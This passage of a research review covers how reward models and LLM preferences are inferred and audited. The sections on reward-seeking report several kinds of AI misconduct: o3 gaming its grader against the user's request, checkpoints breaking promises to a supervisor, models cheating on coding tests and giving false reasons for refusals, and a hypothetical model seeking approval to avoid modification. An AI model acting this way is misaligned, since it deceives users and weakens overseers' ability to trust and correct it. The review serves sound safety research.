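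The implicit reward models did worse when the researchers paraphrased the test responses or translated them into another language, but they matched or outperformed the ordinary reward models when the test moved to mathematics and code. The researchers trace the weakness to reliance on particular tokens. An ordinary reward model scores an internal representation of the text, which can be similar for two paraphrases. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each exact token, so training that raises the score of one sentence can leave the score of its paraphrase unchanged or lower it.

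They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward models picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary ones, yet never generated a valid route themselves. This is possible because the policy can provably score every correct answer at least $\delta$ points above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. When $\delta = \beta$, that factor is about 2.7, so a chance of answering correctly that starts at one in a billion can stay below three in a billion.

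A score that changes with an answer's wording is a poor estimate of what people prefer. It may still describe the policy accurately, since training may have made one wording more likely but not another. An auditor who wants to know how training affected the content of answers should therefore compare several wordings of each answer.

### Recovering a reward from samples

The implicit reward requires both models' output probabilities, which an outside auditor may not have. Inverse reinforcement learning methods instead infer a reward function from observed behaviour. For a language model, researchers collect responses to the same prompts from the policy before and after training. They assume that the trained policy's responses tend to earn more reward, choose a form for the reward function, and adjust it until it scores those responses higher. To test the method, they apply it to a policy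 trained on a known reward and compare the recovered reward with the known one.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) used a maximum-margin method to find a reward function that separates the two sets of responses as widely as possible. It studied two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The known reward came from a toxicity classifier and was higher for less toxic text. The recovered reward was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Its training loss penalised wrongly ordered pairs much more heavily than it rewarded correctly ordered ones.

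The data were 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic, with 500 set aside for testing. The main experiment assumed perfect demonstrations, using toxic sentences to represent the policy before training and non-toxic ones to represent it afterward. The researchers report that the recovered rewards classified 84.2% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. An error analysis in the appendix implies lower accuracy. The smaller model's recovered reward correctly classified only 50% of toxic sentences but 99.2% of non-toxic ones, averaging 74.6%. The larger model's correctly classified 95.2% of toxic sentences and 74.0% of non-toxic ones, averaging 84.6%.

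These figures compare the recovered reward with the dataset's toxicity labels. A faithful copy of the original reward would share the classifier's mistakes, so agreement with the classifier is a better test of recovery. That agreement was 72.0% for the larger model. The method can only learn from a difference in behaviour, so it makes sense that recovery failed in another experiment, where RLHF had hardly changed how toxic the policy was. The smaller model's recovered reward classed every sentence as non-toxic.

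A Bayesian method returns a probability distribution over reward functions, instead of the single function that the maximum-margin method returns. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to continue prompts without toxic language, again using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They paired each trained model's continuations, about 20 tokens long, with those of the original model. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model. They started with a broad prior distribution over the weights and used the Bradley-Terry formula to update it on the pairs. The resulting posterior distribution gives more probability to weights that score the trained model's continuations above the original model's.

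With the average weights, the recovered reward scored the trained model's continuation higher in 75.2% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3% for the 8-billion-parameter one. It correctly ranked a randomly chosen toxic text against a randomly chosen non-toxic one 83% of the time for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. On a second task, where the known reward was a helpfulness reward model, pairwise accuracy was about 73% for both.

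Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a contrastive method, which turns recovery into a guessing game. For each prompt, they mixed one response from the trained policy with $K = 4$ from the original model. They then trained a reward network $R$ to pick out the trained policy's response, using

$$P(\text{response } i \text{ is from the trained policy}) = \frac{\exp R(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} \exp R(x,y_j)}.$$

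The best possible guesser would use the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus any constant for each prompt. So the network learns to estimate the implicit reward, up to the scale $\beta$, from samples alone. The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B, using five public reward models as the known rewards and 50,000 contrasting pairs. The rank correlation between recovered and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results show it as the maximum.) The two rewards agreed on 84–88% of pairwise comparisons.

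The team then broke the recovered reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. The final score is linear in that activity, so each feature's contribution to it can be calculated. To find the features behind reward hacking, where a policy earns reward without doing what the developers wanted, they looked for features that contributed unusually high amounts on known examples. For a policy that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 such features, including groups for restating points and adding needless caveats. Their total contribution separated hacked responses from others better than the original reward did. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so it is less useful for problems nobody has anticipated.

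### Two reward functions that fit the same choices

Even if a reward function fits the observed responses perfectly, it may not be the one the policy was trained on. Suppose every factual question in the data has two possible answers, a correct one with a citation and an incorrect one without. The reference policy gives both equally often, and $\beta = 1$. The trained policy gives the correct answer 88% of the time, which implies a reward gap of about 2 points. The higher reward could be for correctness, the citation, or both.

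Now suppose a new question has a correct answer without a citation and an incorrect answer with one.

| Reward function | Correct answers on the observed questions | Correct answers on the new question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points for correctness | 88% | 88% |
| 2 points for a citation | 88% | 12% |
| 1 point for each | 88% | 50% |

A million more questions of the original kind would measure the 88% more precisely but would not distinguish between the three rows. More data mainly reduces sampling error. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and was still 0.89 with 100,000.

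With a good uncertainty estimate, the auditor would at least know that the data don't settle the new question. Suppose correctness and citation each have a weight, with independent priors centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The observed questions reveal only the sum of the two weights, say 2, give or take 0.1. The choice on the new question depends on the difference between the weights, which the data have not narrowed. The standard deviation of that difference is still 1.4, so either answer could be the likely favourite.

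Bou and colleagues used a common approximation that treats the weights in the posterior as independent. In this example, it would give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.1. The standard deviation of their difference would then be 0.14, a tenth of the correct figure. The auditor would confidently predict an even split on the new question, so a narrow posterior is weak evidence that the ambiguity has been resolved.

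This affects one of their main results. They fed in the pairs over five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior, and tracked the logarithm of the volume of weights that remained plausible. It was −196 when they fitted the pairs in a single round and −897 after five rounds, which they interpret as a large reduction in ambiguity. Pairwise accuracy hardly changed, from 76.0% to 75.2%. With exact Bayesian updating, splitting the same data into rounds does not change the posterior. If both procedures used all the pairs, the extra confidence must have come from the approximation rather than from evidence.

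They also found that the recovered reward was more uncertain about texts unlike the training data. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, this uncertainty identified the affected outputs much better than a toxicity score did. It is useful for detecting unfamiliar texts, but the candidate rewards can still disagree on a text that looks familiar.

With a language model, the auditor can address this more directly by writing the new question and seeing what the policy does. This works for any pair of features the auditor thinks to separate, but not for features that nobody has considered or that the reward function can't represent.

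### Which ambiguities matter

An auditor does not always need to resolve the ambiguity about which reward function explains a model's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) groups reward functions into classes whose members would all produce exactly the same data, so even unlimited data can identify only the right class. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every member of that class leads to the same result.

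The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores is harmless for training but not for comparing prompts. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 passes through training, and eight of these models separated toxic from non-toxic text about equally well. Some of the eight gave large penalties to toxic text, and others gave large bonuses to clean text. Shifting every score by the same amount turns one pattern into the other, so part of this difference may come from the constant and have no effect on training.

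In tasks with several steps, reward can also move between steps without changing the best policy. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any number attached to a situation $s$, with $\Phi = 0$ at the end of the task. Replacing the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

leaves the best policy the same, where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The agent gains points on entering a situation and gives them back on leaving it.

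Rafailov and colleagues show that a token's implicit reward, $\beta$ times its log ratio, equals the token's own reward plus the change it makes in the total reward still expected under the optimal policy. A token can therefore have a high implicit reward just because it tends to lead to a rewarded ending, so highlighting tokens with high implicit reward would not show which ones the original reward model rewarded.

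Skalse and colleagues also note that observed behaviour is consistent with any reward for transitions that cannot happen in the observed environment. This matters only when the environment changes. For example, a reward function inferred from an assistant that can't send email does not predict how that assistant would use email if a developer gave it an email tool.

The form of the data also affects how much an auditor can infer about the reward. If one kind of data can be computed from another, it cannot reveal more than the other does. For instance, a record of each prompt's most likely answer reveals no more than the full probabilities. In the two-answer example, an auditor who knew only that the policy prefers A could not tell that training had raised B's probability more than fourfold.

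### When the agent is imperfect

The derivation of the implicit reward assumes that the policy is exactly optimal. Beigi and colleagues also assume this when they prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. More generally, every method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into choices. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in this model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the standard behavioural models are wrong in most applications.

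The experiment by Chen and colleagues in the previous section shows how large the error can be for a language model. A gap of 0.48 points in the reward model's scores raised a string's log probability by only 0.08. With $\beta = 0.04$, an auditor who assumed the policy was optimal would infer a gap of $0.04 \times 0.08 \approx 0.003$ points, about 150 times too small.

Behaviour does not constrain the reward function at all without some assumption about the agent's competence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, $p(R)$. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

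Reversing both the planner and the reward gives another pair that fits the same behaviour, because a planner that minimises $-R$ acts exactly like one that maximises $R$. A chatbot that flatters its users might therefore want to flatter them and do it well, or want to be honest and fail every time. Watching it for longer would not show which is true, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

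Preferring the simplest explanation may not justify rejecting the second account of the chatbot, though most people would find that account far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They argue that the simplest pairs include absurd ones, such as a planner that always produces the observed policy combined with a reward of zero for everything. This pair takes little more code than the policy itself, while a pair that captures what we would ordinarily call someone's aims and biases takes more. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because an artificial one could give any chosen pair a very short description.

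They conclude that the observer must add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that the observer cannot get from observation alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and largely agree on them. For example, an observer might assume that a person who loses at chess was trying to win.

Researchers who study language models have an advantage in inferring the reward used in training, because developers know the training objective and the algorithm. As the string example shows, however, knowing the objective is not enough if training stopped early. This knowledge is less helpful for finding out what the trained policy pursues, because nobody knows what planner, if any, operates inside the network. Bou and colleagues offer their framework as a way to verify "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve", but their experiments test only whether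 the recovered reward matches the one they used in training.

### Training on the recovered reward

All three teams also trained new policies on the rewards they recovered. In Joselowitz and colleagues' smaller model, this training cut the rate of toxic continuations from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. Training on a reward recovered after the failed RLHF run raised the rate to 16.5%. Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their new policies with the originals, and the new ones won 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean GPT-4 could not tell them apart.

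The researchers now use the recovered reward as a training target rather than a diagnostic. They train a fresh copy of the original model, so the audited policy does not change, but they need evidence other than the recovered reward to judge the new policy.

To test their inferred rewards, Bou and colleagues trained models on them and compared the average reward and the KL divergence from the starting model during training with those of a run on the original reward. They also measured toxicity on a held-out set of high-risk prompts, averaged over five runs, and read samples of the text. The reward from the first of five rounds failed these checks. Training was unstable, and the policy avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, the text was fluent and toxicity fell about as much as under the original reward.

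The checks show that the later rewards were good enough to reduce toxicity on prompts of this kind, but not that the team had found the original reward. In the citation example, a policy trained to add citations would behave the same on every observed question as one trained to be correct, and both would pass a check on similar questions.

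## Testing whether a measured preference guides behaviour

A utility or reward function that fits a model's past choices may still fail to predict what the model does next. Researchers can check this by measuring a preference in one setting and seeing whether it predicts behaviour in another. They can also change something the behaviour might depend on, such as the model's belief about what its grader rewards, and see whether the behaviour changes.

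### Fitting a utility to a model's choices

The simplest way to measure what a model prefers is to ask it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, in the style of "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and asked each model to reply with only the letter of the state it would prefer. They asked each question with the descriptions in both orders, so a model that always replied "A" would be scored as indifferent.

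Repeated answers give the probability that a model chooses one outcome over another. To turn these probabilities into utilities, the team used a formula named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of outcome $i$ varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with average $m_i$ and variance $v_i$. On each occasion, the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of picking outcome 1 over outcome 2 is therefore

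$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $z$. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the chooser picks the better outcome 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, the figure is 69%. The Bradley-Terry formula also turns a gap between scores into a probability, but Thurstone's version estimates how settled each utility is as well.

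If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would show circular preferences, which no single scale can fit. In the largest language models, fewer than 1% of sets were circular. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. The team estimated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

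Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems and increasingly use them to guide decisions. Coherent choices alone don't support the second claim. The team's more direct evidence comes from open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. But the model is still stating what it would choose, even without options labelled A and B, so these results don't show that the preference affects anything else it does.

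### Whether a preferred outcome leads to better work

People often work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of seven language models. They first repeated the choice procedure for four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting different policies. For each model and each kind of outcome, they fitted utilities to some of the choices and used those utilities to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

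Developers presumably did not intend some of these preferences. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an essay on an experiment of this kind, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more highly than Christians. If rankings like these affected the quality of a model's work, some users would get worse help without knowing why.

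To test whether models' measured preferences guide their behaviour, Zhou and Ackerman asked the models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. The researchers compared pairs of texts whose prompts differed only in that outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair by majority vote, without seeing the promised outcomes.

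Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is consistent with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

Perhaps the judges could not tell good work from bad, or the models could not vary the quality of their work. To check, the researchers changed other parts of the prompt.

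| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The plea for effort made a reliable difference in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also measurably changed the texts. For example, it lengthened incident reports by about 66 words, compared with fewer than 2 when the sponsor promised a preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one.

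The models could write better than they did under the ordinary prompt, because a plea for effort clearly improved their texts. But texts written for a preferred outcome were no better than those from the ordinary prompt. A wider gap in utility between the two outcomes did not improve the texts, and on the essay task, neither did letting the models reason before they wrote.

The success of the plea shows that the test can detect better work. It doesn't show that outcomes can motivate a model, because a plea for effort is an instruction and developers train models to follow instructions. The harmful causes are a closer comparison, because those prompts changed only what success would bring about. But the researchers picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the worse texts may reflect a mild form of refusal.

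I think the experiment is good evidence against a sizeable average effect of these rankings on these tasks. The models' choices were consistent enough to predict other choices with 94% accuracy, but they did not detectably predict the quality of the models' writing.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

A preference can affect behaviour without acting as an incentive. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. They ranked the recipients by each model's choices between pairs, and also asked the model to rank 36 of them directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

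In separate conversations, the researchers asked which of two recipients a user should donate to. The models' advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among the recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low. A user who asks for advice could therefore be affected by a preference that neither the user nor the developer knows about.

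Preferences predicted the models' task performance much less well. The researchers gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn a donation for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient highly, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, including cybersecurity challenges, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

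Refusals on the reading questions were also mixed. One model refused more often when the money would go to a recipient it ranked low, and another did the opposite. The models' stated reasons were unreliable. In some refusals, the model cited a rule against cheating, although the pattern of refusals suggested that the recipient was the real reason.

These differences may be partly because some tasks resembled the original measurement more closely than others. "Which should I donate to?" is similar to "Which do you prefer?", whereas answering a question about a passage does not involve choosing between recipients. The donation prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have signalled that the models could apply their own preferences.

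Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training for helpfulness may override the preferences, or the preferences may be learned associations that are too shallow to affect effort. The difference matters for safety because preferences suppressed by helpfulness training could reappear in a model with less of that training. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but researchers could do so by varying the amount of helpfulness training and measuring both the preferences and the performance each time.

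### Choice tasks and games

A model that recommends a donation gives up nothing itself. Games can put a concern for others in conflict with the model's own score. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three language models 15 choice tasks, most of them standard in behavioural economics, and also had them play three games with a scripted partner. They fitted the same utility function to both kinds of behaviour. Apart from a constant scale, it is

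$$U = w_1\big[\lambda Y + (1-\lambda)X\big] + w_2 E - w_3\,|X-Y|,$$

where $X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ is its partner's and $E$ is the benefit to the environment. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ show how much the model cares about money, the environment and equality. The altruism parameter $\lambda$ divides its concern for money between the two players. At 0, only its own earnings count, and at 0.5, both players' earnings count equally.

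In the public goods game, for example, each player receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.5 tokens to the contributor, for a net loss of 0.5, and gives 0.8 to the partner. If only money matters, a player with $\lambda = 0.5$ values contributing a token at $0.5 \times (-0.5) + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.15$ and should contribute all ten, while a player with $\lambda = 0$ should contribute none.

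In the choice tasks, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's earnings, but in every game their estimated altruism was close to zero. They also gave the environment less weight in the games than in the choice tasks.

A model that cares about its partner might still look selfish in a game if it fails to contribute because it overlooks the later rounds. The researchers therefore included short-sighted planning, random choices and a habit of repeating the last move in their fit. They also looked at the final round separately, since there are no later rounds to plan for. In all three games, the models still earned more for themselves in that round than the preferences from the choice tasks predicted.

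Play in one game was a better guide to play in another. The researchers gave the models 23 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They estimated preferences and decision habits from play in one game and used them to predict moves in another. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as assuming that the model would follow its persona's instructions perfectly. However, the models had the same persona instructions in both games, which must account for some of the similarity, so the result may not extend to models without such instructions.

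### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from their choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in simulated medical decisions. Four language models read about a patient and estimated the probability $p$ that the patient had a disease. In a separate prompt, each model chose to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

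Let $c_{FP}$ measure how bad a false alarm is and $c_{FN}$ how bad a missed disease is. If the probability of disease is $p$, the expected loss is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ for diagnosing the disease and $p\,c_{FN}$ for ruling it out. If a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, a model that can't defer should diagnose the disease whenever $p$ is above 20%. By comparing a model's probabilities with its decisions, the researchers could estimate the relative losses that best explained those decisions, including the loss from deferring. They also asked the models to state these losses.

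The stated costs correctly predicted only 24–60% of the decisions, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked for them. The inferred costs matched 61–82%, partly because the researchers inferred them from the same decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, so any very low cost of deferring would match their decisions. For Llama 4 Scout, the best stated costs matched 60.4% of decisions and the inferred costs matched 61.3%.

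The inferred costs also changed with the prompt. When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, the models deferred less, even if the probability was their own earlier estimate, so their decisions implied a higher cost of deferring. A preference inferred from one prompt may therefore not describe the model's behaviour under another, even when the decision is the same.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

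All these tests measure a preference and then look for signs of it elsewhere. They can't distinguish a model that writes honest reports because its developers want honesty from one that writes them because it believes its grader rewards honesty.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published in July 2026 by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to separate the two. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. High reward is not enough to meet this definition because, as Turner argued, a policy can earn reward without pursuing it. In one clear case, a user asked for a random odd number, but metadata in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about the grader and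 gave an even number.

A researcher could test for reward-seeking by stating the grader's preference in the prompt. But the model may recognise the test or disbelieve the claim. OpenAI notes in its post on the method that models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. In one transcript, a model facing a conflict between a grader and users sided with the users because it thought graders would reward this, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to the users.

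The team therefore changed the models' beliefs through synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents that treat some claim as true. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a harmless feature of computer code and two parties who disagree about it. For example, the grader might prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops.
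2. They describe a world in which this is true, and a language model expands the description into thousands of news articles, memos and other documents. These say what each party prefers but not how AI models behave, because a model might simply imitate the behaviour it read about.
3. They finetune one copy of the model under test on these documents.
4. They finetune a second copy on documents in which the two parties' preferences are swapped.
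5. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each uses list comprehensions.

The two parties have to disagree because early experiments, in which the documents described only one party, ran into a problem the researchers call belief transfer. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European Union law favoured list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would support the law and began writing list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wants to help users might reasonably infer that they want whatever the grader rewards. It has no reason to infer this if the documents say that users want the opposite.

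The second copy is necessary because a model already has coding habits. Suppose it normally uses list comprehensions 80% of the time. In the first copy, where the grader prefers them, the rate rises to 85%. In the second, where users prefer them and the grader prefers loops, it falls to 60%. The second copy alone might suggest that the model follows users' preferences, since it still uses list comprehensions most of the time. The 25-point difference between the copies shows that the model shifts towards the style the grader prefers.

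The researchers usually express this difference in log-odds. Let $p_1$ be the share of solutions with the feature in the copy where the grader prefers it, and $p_2$ the share in the copy where the grader prefers the alternative. The gap is

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model agrees with the grader. Log-odds are useful when a feature is already so common or so rare that its frequency has little room to change. The gap in the example above is 1.33. A change from 98% to 99.5% is only 1.5 percentage points, but it gives a similar gap of 1.40.

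The team also balanced the number and length of the documents about each party. In an earlier experiment with two opposing sets of documents about reward hacking, Anthropic used 92.3 million tokens for one set and 149.9 million for the other, so it had to test intermediate versions of its models to judge whether the imbalance mattered.

### How the grader's influence grew during training

The team applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, from an o3-family training run that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the researchers measured three features: list comprehensions, quotation mark style and error handling. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and the European Union. The average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, though the strength of the trend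 varied between the sets of tasks.

The gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little. They should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from documents, so this is good evidence that the change was specific to the grader. However, later checkpoints may have recalled facts about graders more readily during coding tasks without having a stronger preference for reward.

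The researchers also tested a higher-stakes choice. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
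|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it was given the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made it dishonest. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both discussed honesty at length. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone, which could be misleading.

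The late checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time, so an auditor who saw only that copy might conclude that the model was honest. But the other copy, which had the same training except for the documents, broke its promise nearly every time. In this setting, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, which no score of the first copy's answers could have shown.

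Counting how often a model mentions its grader gives a weaker signal. On other tasks designed to expose reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 family reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. These rates barely distinguish the checkpoints, although the tasks differed from those in the promise experiment. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

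### Models with a known answer, and the method's limits

Nobody knows in advance how reward-seeking an ordinary model is, so the team also tested models whose tendencies they had created. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. The result was weakest for the version trained to please users, perhaps because the extra training did not fully overcome the original model's tendency to favour the grader.

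A second check used models that the team had not trained. Another research group had taught a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. On average, its behaviour shifted by 86 percentage points towards what the grader rewarded, compared with 33 for the original model. A cheating version of Kimi K2.5 also shifted more than its original, but only by 15 points compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the larger shifts suggest a broader sensitivity to what the grader rewards.

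A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one, because the model may not care about the grader or may not recall the new belief during the task. Højmark and colleagues found that on some tasks the models seldom recalled the documents' contents. They also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favours one party.

The method measures reward-seeking only on the tasks it uses, and a model that follows the grader when coding may not do so in conversation. The results also come from checkpoints without safety training, so they may not apply to the o3 model that OpenAI released. More capable models may be better at recognising that the documents are false, especially if developers train them to do so.

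Even a large gap does not show why a model follows its grader. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while another might pursue some other goal and seek approval so that its developers don't modify it. Both would respond to the documents the same way, but they could behave very differently once they believed nobody was grading them.

### Looking for the grader inside the model

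Researchers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it is aware of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found such signs even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

Anthropic studied this further in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), a report on the two models' abilities and risks. The company used a tool that translates internal activity into written descriptions, and compared the results with those from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity. Both methods detected unspoken awareness of the grader, which grew during training and was most common in coding environments where a model could easily exploit the grader. This awareness usually seemed to be only a passive belief that someone would grade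 the work, but in some cases the model appeared to choose its actions to satisfy the grader.

A probe can detect a model's awareness of a grader, but it can't show whether that awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic tested this by steering the model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs. When Anthropic suppressed the pattern for grader awareness, some habits that graders seemed to encourage became less common, and the model received less reward in training environments.

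These changes mostly affected style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that behaved well only to please its grader might have behaved worse when it was less aware of being graded. But suppressing a pattern in a finished model does not show how the model would have turned out if training had never strengthened that pattern. Anthropic also found that making the training environments look more like real use changed some of the same habits considerably, while grader awareness fell modestly at most. Grader awareness can therefore explain only part of those habits.

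## How optimising a score changes what it measures

Training on a reward model's scores changes what the policy writes, so the reward model has to score text that is increasingly unlike the text it learned from. The scores can then keep rising after the quality they are meant to measure has stopped improving. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It has several causes, and a remedy for one may not address another.

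### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimisation can break the link between a goal and the measure that stands in for it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional effects come from ordinary error. If careless labels lead a reward model to overrate some mediocre answers, a search for high scores will tend to find those answers. The highest-scoring answers are usually good, but they also tend to be overrated. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because it occurs with any inexact measure.

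Extremal effects occur when optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose the true quality of an answer $x$ hundred words long is $x - x^2/10$, which is 0.9 at 100 words and 1.6 at 200. A reward model trained only on answers of those two lengths might fit a straight line through the two points. For an answer of 1,000 words, the line predicts 7.2, but the true quality is 0. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they involve a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up.

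Causal effects occur when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it. Careful writers tend to cite sources, so a reward model may learn to reward citations. If developers only use the reward model to choose among existing answers, preferring those with citations still favours careful work. But a policy trained on the reward can learn to add citations without taking more care, and then citations no longer indicate careful work. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore distinguish selection, which can cause regressional and extremal effects, from intervention, which is necessary for causal effects.

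Adversarial effects occur only when an agent has goals of its own. The version of o3 that gave an even number because its grader rewarded even numbers exploited its knowledge of the measure. An agent can also make what it wants correlate with what someone else is selecting for. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created such a correlation between the keyword "AI" and quality, but a capable model that wanted to preserve one of its habits might create a similar one itself.

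### Choosing the best of 100 answers

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let an answer's score be $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is its quality and $E$ is the reward model's error. Suppose $Q$ and $E$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

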